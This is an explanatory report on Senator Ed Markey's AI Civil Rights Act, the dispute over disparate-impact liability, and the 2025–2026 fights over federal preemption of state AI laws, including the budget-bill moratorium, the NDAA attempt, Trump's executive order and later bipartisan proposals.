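The bill's list of consequential actions includes bail, sentencing, border screening, elections and government benefits. ACLU of Oregon also lists welfare benefits among the areas the bill covers. But the 2025 version covers deployers only if they use the algorithm for a commercial act, meaning one done for money or something else of value. A state agency deciding who gets food assistance probably doesn't meet that test. The 2024 version covered uses "in or affecting interstate commerce", which made it easier to argue that the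 bill covered agencies.

Markey partly made up for this by expanding the definition of a developer to include anyone who builds an algorithm for a government entity. A company selling fraud-detection software to a welfare agency would have to check it and, if harm was plausible, pay for an audit. A person wrongly denied benefits might be able to sue that company. The agency would probably owe no yearly assessment, so the developer would have no summaries to review. An agency that built its own software might count as a developer, but courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government.

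Markey's Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems (BIAS) Act would require federal agencies that use, fund or oversee algorithms to have civil rights offices with experts on bias, according to FedScoop. It would not require this of state and local agencies.

### The fight over disparate impact

The AI Civil Rights Act would expand disparate impact, a legal doctrine that the Trump administration is trying to abandon. The Supreme Court first recognized the doctrine in 1971, and Congress wrote it into job discrimination law 20 years later, according to Law360's *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action on AI Bias*. In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it as far as possible. The FTC followed in August 2026 with a nonbinding policy statement, which both of its commissioners approved, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate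 impact*.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called disparate impact claims "nearly impossible to square with our colorblind Constitution". Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact as a Basis for Section 5 Claims* reports his argument that such claims punish businesses without evidence of intent and push them to make decisions by race to avoid liability. The FTC also objected that almost any policy affects different groups differently, and said that Congress could have explicitly given it the power to bring these claims.

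Markey's bill would do that, which answers the objection about the FTC's authority but not the constitutional one. A commission that considers the doctrine unlawful would also be reluctant to enforce the law, so state attorneys general and private lawsuits would matter more, at least until the commission's membership changed.

Ferguson's worry about race-based decisions has some merit, because a company that fears lawsuits may aim for equal pass rates instead of the best model. A 1991 law already bans setting different pass marks for each race in hiring, and Markey's bill separately bans other kinds of discrimination. But a company could still test many models and choose one partly because of its results by race. The example's fix of ignoring graduation dates is easier to defend because it applies the same rule to everyone.

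Townhall's *Introducing the AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), a conservative column, objected that treating a disparity alone as proof of intentional harm was "patently absurd". Drawing on the economist Thomas Sowell, it argued that differences between groups have many causes, including health, education and family structure. The bill does not treat a disparity as proof of intent, because it does not require intent at all, and it allows disparities that the company can justify. Sowell's point still matters for the burden of proof, because a company with an innocent explanation would have to prove that its practice was necessary.

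Supporters think that a law based on intent would miss most algorithmic discrimination. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), from the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, argues that companies rarely design AI to discriminate, and that secrecy and complexity make it hard to discover when a system treats people differently. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* gives a supporting example, a 2019 study of an algorithm that helped choose patients for extra medical care. The algorithm used past medical costs to measure need, although hospitals had spent less on Black patients who were just as sick. The researchers estimated that removing the bias would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is close to an ideal case for Markey's test because nobody had to intend the result and a better measure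 of need could serve the same purpose.

Developers could also face conflicting demands. In July 2026, the FTC proposed treating an AI company's conduct as deceptive if it steers a system's outputs away from what users reasonably expect, which generally includes accuracy. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the proposal cited Colorado's rule against disparate impacts as one cause of such steering. A statute like Markey's would override an agency's policy statement, but a developer might still have to argue that in court.

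### Cost and breadth

When Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's law on AI discrimination in 2024, he objected that it regulated results regardless of intent and created a "complex compliance regime". Those concerns also apply to Markey's bill, which has no exceptions for small deployers, while Colorado's law had some. A ten-person company that rented a résumé screener would have to check it for harm. Because harm is nearly always plausible in hiring, the company would probably have to pay for its own audit, even if the developer had already had the product audited.

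Supporters can answer that software found to be low-risk in the first check doesn't need an audit, and that developers must share the information their customers need. In *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), an announcement from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson argued that companies should demonstrate that such tools are fair before using them on the public. Her argument is a good reason to audit the product, but a weaker reason to audit it again for every small customer. Markey could exempt small deployers from the second audit and still keep the ban on discrimination. His platform bill already exempts small businesses from its bias assessment.

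The bill's breadth is harder to fix, because the FTC could add any computational process it considered appropriate to the definition of a covered algorithm. An ambitious commission could use that power to regulate simple spreadsheets. The Lawyers' Committee defends a broad, technology-neutral law because it can keep up with new kinds of AI. But a hostile commission could use the same discretion to write narrow rules on opting out and appeals, which would disappoint the bill's supporters.

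The Senate sent the AI Civil Rights Act to the Commerce Committee on the day Markey reintroduced it, and the committee had taken no further action by September 2026, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025). The 2024 version died in committee. Dozens of organizations, including the NAACP and the AFL-CIO, support the new version, but all five of its Senate sponsors are Democrats. The BIAS Act has been in the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee since January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026* (2026).

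## Why does he oppose federal limits on state AI laws, and has he prevailed?

Markey opposes federal limits on state AI laws mainly because Congress has passed few AI rules of its own, so overriding state laws would often leave nothing in their place. He has mostly been on the winning side in Congress, where attempts to override state laws through a budget bill and a defense bill both failed in 2025. But he has not stopped Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order, which uses lawsuits and federal money to pressure states.

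### The House moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium in their budget reconciliation bill on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". According to Inside Global Tech, the original text exempted laws that mainly removed obstacles to AI, requirements that came from federal law or applied equally to comparable systems without AI, and reasonable, cost-based fees that treated AI like other technology. Republicans added an exemption for laws with criminal penalties before the House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

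A state could therefore still have enforced a general ban on job discrimination against an employer whose software was biased, but probably not a law requiring audits of hiring software. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* lists state limits on face recognition among the laws at risk. Markey had failed three times to get a federal moratorium on government use of that technology, and this provision could have suspended the limits states had set in the meantime.

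Markey attacked the House provision on the Senate floor on June 3. He said the moratorium could stop states from restricting ads that promote dangerous weight-loss drugs to teenage girls, or algorithms that wrongly deny medical care to older people. He also said that 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, had written to Congress that morning to oppose it. The Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) prints the speech under Jeff Merkley's name. This is evidently an error, because the speaker calls himself the author of the AI Civil Rights Act and the wording matches *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025), from Markey's office.

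His main argument drew on Congress's failure to regulate social media, where he said states had stepped in to protect children and privacy. Now, he said, Republicans wanted to stop the states without offering a plan of their own. He said Congress could pass a national law instead, but he saw no Republican interest in one.

Markey also threatened a point of order under the Byrd Rule, which restricts reconciliation bills to budget-related provisions. Supporters of a provision need 60 votes to overcome such an objection, and Republicans held 53 Senate seats.

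### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, got around that problem by tying the provision to the budget. His version, released on June 5, made some federal broadband money conditional on a state not regulating AI for ten years. It also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws, according to a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposes preemption (ARI 2025). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, later let a version of the provision go forward. By then Markey had announced that he would try to remove it by amendment, which takes only a simple majority.

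The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. The Senate version would have restricted access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text put the whole $42 billion federal broadband program at risk. Divided evenly among 50 states, the fund comes to $10 million each and the broadband program to $840 million. Many states could have given up $10 million to keep their AI laws, but few could have given up $840 million.

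On June 29, Cruz agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to keep her state's legal protections for children and musicians. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted several kinds of law, including those on child safety. But a law could lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

Markey called the compromise "a wolf in sheep's clothing" because it still let the administration use broadband funding as a weapon and still prevented states from protecting children online. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects similar criticism from two dozen groups. The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, made the most specific criticism, using the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans copying artists' voices without permission.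 Nearly all of that law's burden falls on AI companies, so the exemption would probably not have protected it. The same is true of almost any law aimed at a harm specific to AI. Courts might have read the clause more narrowly, but states would have needed years of litigation to find out.

### Who removed the moratorium?

Cantwell and Markey filed an amendment on June 30 to strike the whole provision. Blackburn then abandoned her deal with Cruz and offered her own amendment to strike it. The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

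Markey's office has given him a larger role over time in the amendment that removed the AI moratorium. On the day of the vote, his office's *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium* (2025) called the amendment "co-sponsored" by Markey, Cantwell and Blackburn. By March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) was describing it as "led" by the three. The Congressional Record (2025) lists it as Blackburn Amendment No. 2814. The draft text names only Blackburn and Cantwell, although Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) also names Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins among those who submitted it.

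According to Cantwell's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she introduced the amendment with Markey before introducing the same one with Blackburn. Markey was an early organizer of the opposition and helped write the first version, but Blackburn's change of mind decided the outcome.

Some Republicans joined because they valued their own states' AI laws, and some because they worried about losing broadband grants, as Axios (2025) reported. Seventeen Republican governors had asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. Blackburn said that states should be free to protect people until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation", so she objected to the timing of preemption more than to preemption itself.

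Fewer senators therefore agreed with Markey than the 99–1 vote suggests. Only Tillis voted no, so Cruz voted to strike his own provision once the deal had collapsed. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, concluded that the moratorium failed because of how Republicans had written it to fit reconciliation, not because nearly every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws. The House vote on the bill had been much closer. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she regretted voting for the bill because of the AI provision, and her vote alone would have been enough to defeat the bill.

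### The attempt to use the defense bill

In November 2025, supporters of preemption tried again, this time by adding it to the NDAA for fiscal 2026. The defense bill is not subject to the Byrd Rule, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed some Democratic votes.

Markey and Elizabeth Warren, the other senator from Massachusetts, used that fact in a November 20 letter asking Senate Democrats to oppose any version of the NDAA that included the moratorium (Markey and Warren, 2025). They wrote that Democrats had "direct control" over whether it became law and warned that it could block state action on electricity prices, data centers, children's safety and discrimination.

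The final text, released in early December, left preemption out. Markey claimed a victory over "Big Tech's lobbying". The letter probably helped by making the threat of lost Democratic votes more credible, but its effect is hard to separate from the objections of governors and other Republicans.

### What the executive order does

Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws later that month. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, because federal preemption has to come from the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized. The order therefore directs federal agencies to use their existing powers.

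The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws and make states that have them ineligible for some broadband money. The order also directs the FTC to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI rules, and asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override them too.

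A 2023 Supreme Court decision weakens the interstate commerce argument. The Court rejected a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A state could cite that decision to defend an AI law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike. The funding conditions are vulnerable for a different reason, which is that agencies generally need authority from Congress to attach new conditions to grants.

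### Two bills to block the order

In December 2025, Markey introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which would prohibit the administration from implementing Trump's executive order. Ten Democratic senators and the independent Bernie Sanders backed the bill, but no Republicans did, according to *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump's Illegal Executive Order* (2026), from Senator Welch's office.

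Markey also filed the bill as an amendment to legislation funding the government. The president would probably have vetoed a separate bill that blocked his own order, but a president is less likely to veto a whole spending package over one clause.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the GUARDRAILS Act in March 2026. The bill would repeal the order and stop it from taking effect, so that states would not lose federal funds for regulating AI, according to Senator Murphy's office. Markey's bill would have nearly the same effect by barring agencies from implementing the order. Schatz's bill had a House companion from the start. Neither bill would stop a private company from suing a state over its AI law.

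Neither bill has become law, and neither has a Republican sponsor. Republicans joined the 99 to 1 vote to remove a clause from a budget bill, but they were not willing to sponsor a rebuke to Trump.

### What the order has achieved

Markey predicted in January that the courts would strike the order down, but the administration won the first case. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law on AI discrimination. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court then blocked enforcement, and state lawmakers advanced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one.

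That was a success for the administration, and it came against the state law that most resembles Markey's AI Civil Rights Act. It is weaker evidence that the administration's legal theory is sound, because the state had agreed to the pause before the court acted. In a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, writes that the department relied on a private company to sue and would have a harder time bringing cases alone. Each lawsuit can also address only one law.

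The order had achieved less through funding. The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline, and by late June it had published neither its list of onerous state laws nor the notice on broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission could not start its work without that list. The FTC proposed its policy statement in July, about four months late.

The threat does not seem to have discouraged state legislatures on a large scale, though a threat can do so even before any agency acts on it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

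### The proposals of 2026

The White House also went back to Congress, releasing a legislative framework on March 20 that called for overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Technology companies and venture capitalists praised it, while lawmakers in states with strong AI laws criticized it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Markey accused Trump of repaying Big Tech's campaign donations and urged Congress to pass his States' Right to Regulate AI Act instead.

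Two days before the White House framework, Blackburn, whose amendment had removed the moratorium, released a draft bill that would create a single federal rulebook and override conflicting state laws. This was consistent with her 2025 position, but it meant that Markey had lost his most useful Republican ally.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a narrower draft, the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use and sell AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would also replace the safety laws for frontier models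 in California, New York and Illinois with federal requirements, which state attorneys general could enforce.

The Obernolte-Trahan draft is harder to attack than the 2025 moratorium because it offers federal rules in return. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. State laws on biased hiring software or chatbots for children, the harms Markey emphasizes most, would largely survive because they regulate how AI is used. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling", leaving states unable to respond if the federal rules proved too weak.

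A Senate plan reported in September would go further in both regulating AI developers and overriding state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes talks among Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their plan would require developers to design AI products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published any text, so it was unclear how many.

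Klobuchar cosponsored Blackburn's amendment in 2025 and Markey's bill against the executive order, but she was now negotiating a plan that included preemption. Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee from January, also supports a uniform federal standard, according to Jung. The new Democratic majority makes a moratorium without federal rules very unlikely to pass the Senate. Markey may find it harder to persuade his own party not to trade state authority for strong federal safety rules.

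### The case for preemption

Supporters of preemption start with the number of state laws. By May 2025, lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 draft AI bills that year, according to The Markup (2025), which cited figures from the Transparency Coalition, a group that favors AI regulation. Two months later, Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposed. These counts depend on what qualifies as an AI bill. Most bills never pass, but companies have to track them as well as obey the laws in force.

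The cost of complying with differing state laws falls most heavily on small companies, so Obernolte rejected the claim that the moratorium was a gift to Big Tech. Suppose 20 states each required a different bias test for hiring software, at $20,000 per test. Google could easily absorb the $400,000 total, but the same amount could pay several engineers at a start-up.

A second argument is that AI is inherently interstate commerce. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives the federal government the job of regulating such commerce. This argument is most convincing for laws on how companies build models, because a company can show different notices to users in Ohio and California but is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for each state. The strictest large state can therefore set the rules for everyone,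 including people who can't vote there.

Supporters also argue that conflicting rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce pointed to Europe, which he said would never let its member countries regulate AI by themselves. Londono (2026) argued in October that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the patchwork of state laws. That paper, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, was a response from the libertarian Cato Institute to Cantwell's framework for frontier AI.

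Markey's best reply is that the 2025 proposals would have removed many state rules without replacing them. The European comparison supports him, because the European Union limited its members' freedom to regulate by adopting a detailed AI law. He can also point out that states often act first and that Congress has repeatedly failed to regulate technology. A ten-year ban would have removed much of the pressure on Congress to act, because companies would already have had the freedom they wanted nationwide and little reason to accept a federal law.

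Markey is less convincing on cost. In his June speech he said the country could have "an AI revolution" and protect civil rights too, but he did not explain how a small company should cope with many different state requirements. A federal floor would not solve that problem, although it could reduce the differences if states decided the national standard was good enough.

### Would he accept any preemption?

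Markey has accepted preemption before. The 1998 children's privacy law, which he helped write, bars states from imposing liability on website operators in a way that is "inconsistent" with the federal rules. In *Jones v. Google*, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that families could still sue under state laws that forbid the same conduct as the federal one. A state rule would be harder to defend if it contradicted the federal system, for example by punishing a website for collecting a child's data after the parent had given the consent that federal law requires. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Markey also helped write, overrides state and local rules that prevent companies from offering telephone service.

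So Markey does not oppose all preemption. Both of those laws came with federal rules and an agency to enforce them, and the children's privacy law overrides only state rules that conflict with it. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws even where no federal rule covered the same harm. His opposition to it is consistent with his record, although some of his language about states' rights suggests a broader principle than he has followed.

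The 2026 proposals are a harder test of his position because they would override state laws while also creating new federal duties. His AI Civil Rights Act would leave stricter state laws in place, which suggests that he now prefers federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, even when the federal standard is strong. In the June speech, he invited Republicans to a "serious conversation" about regulation, but he named no federal standard he would accept in exchange for overriding state laws.
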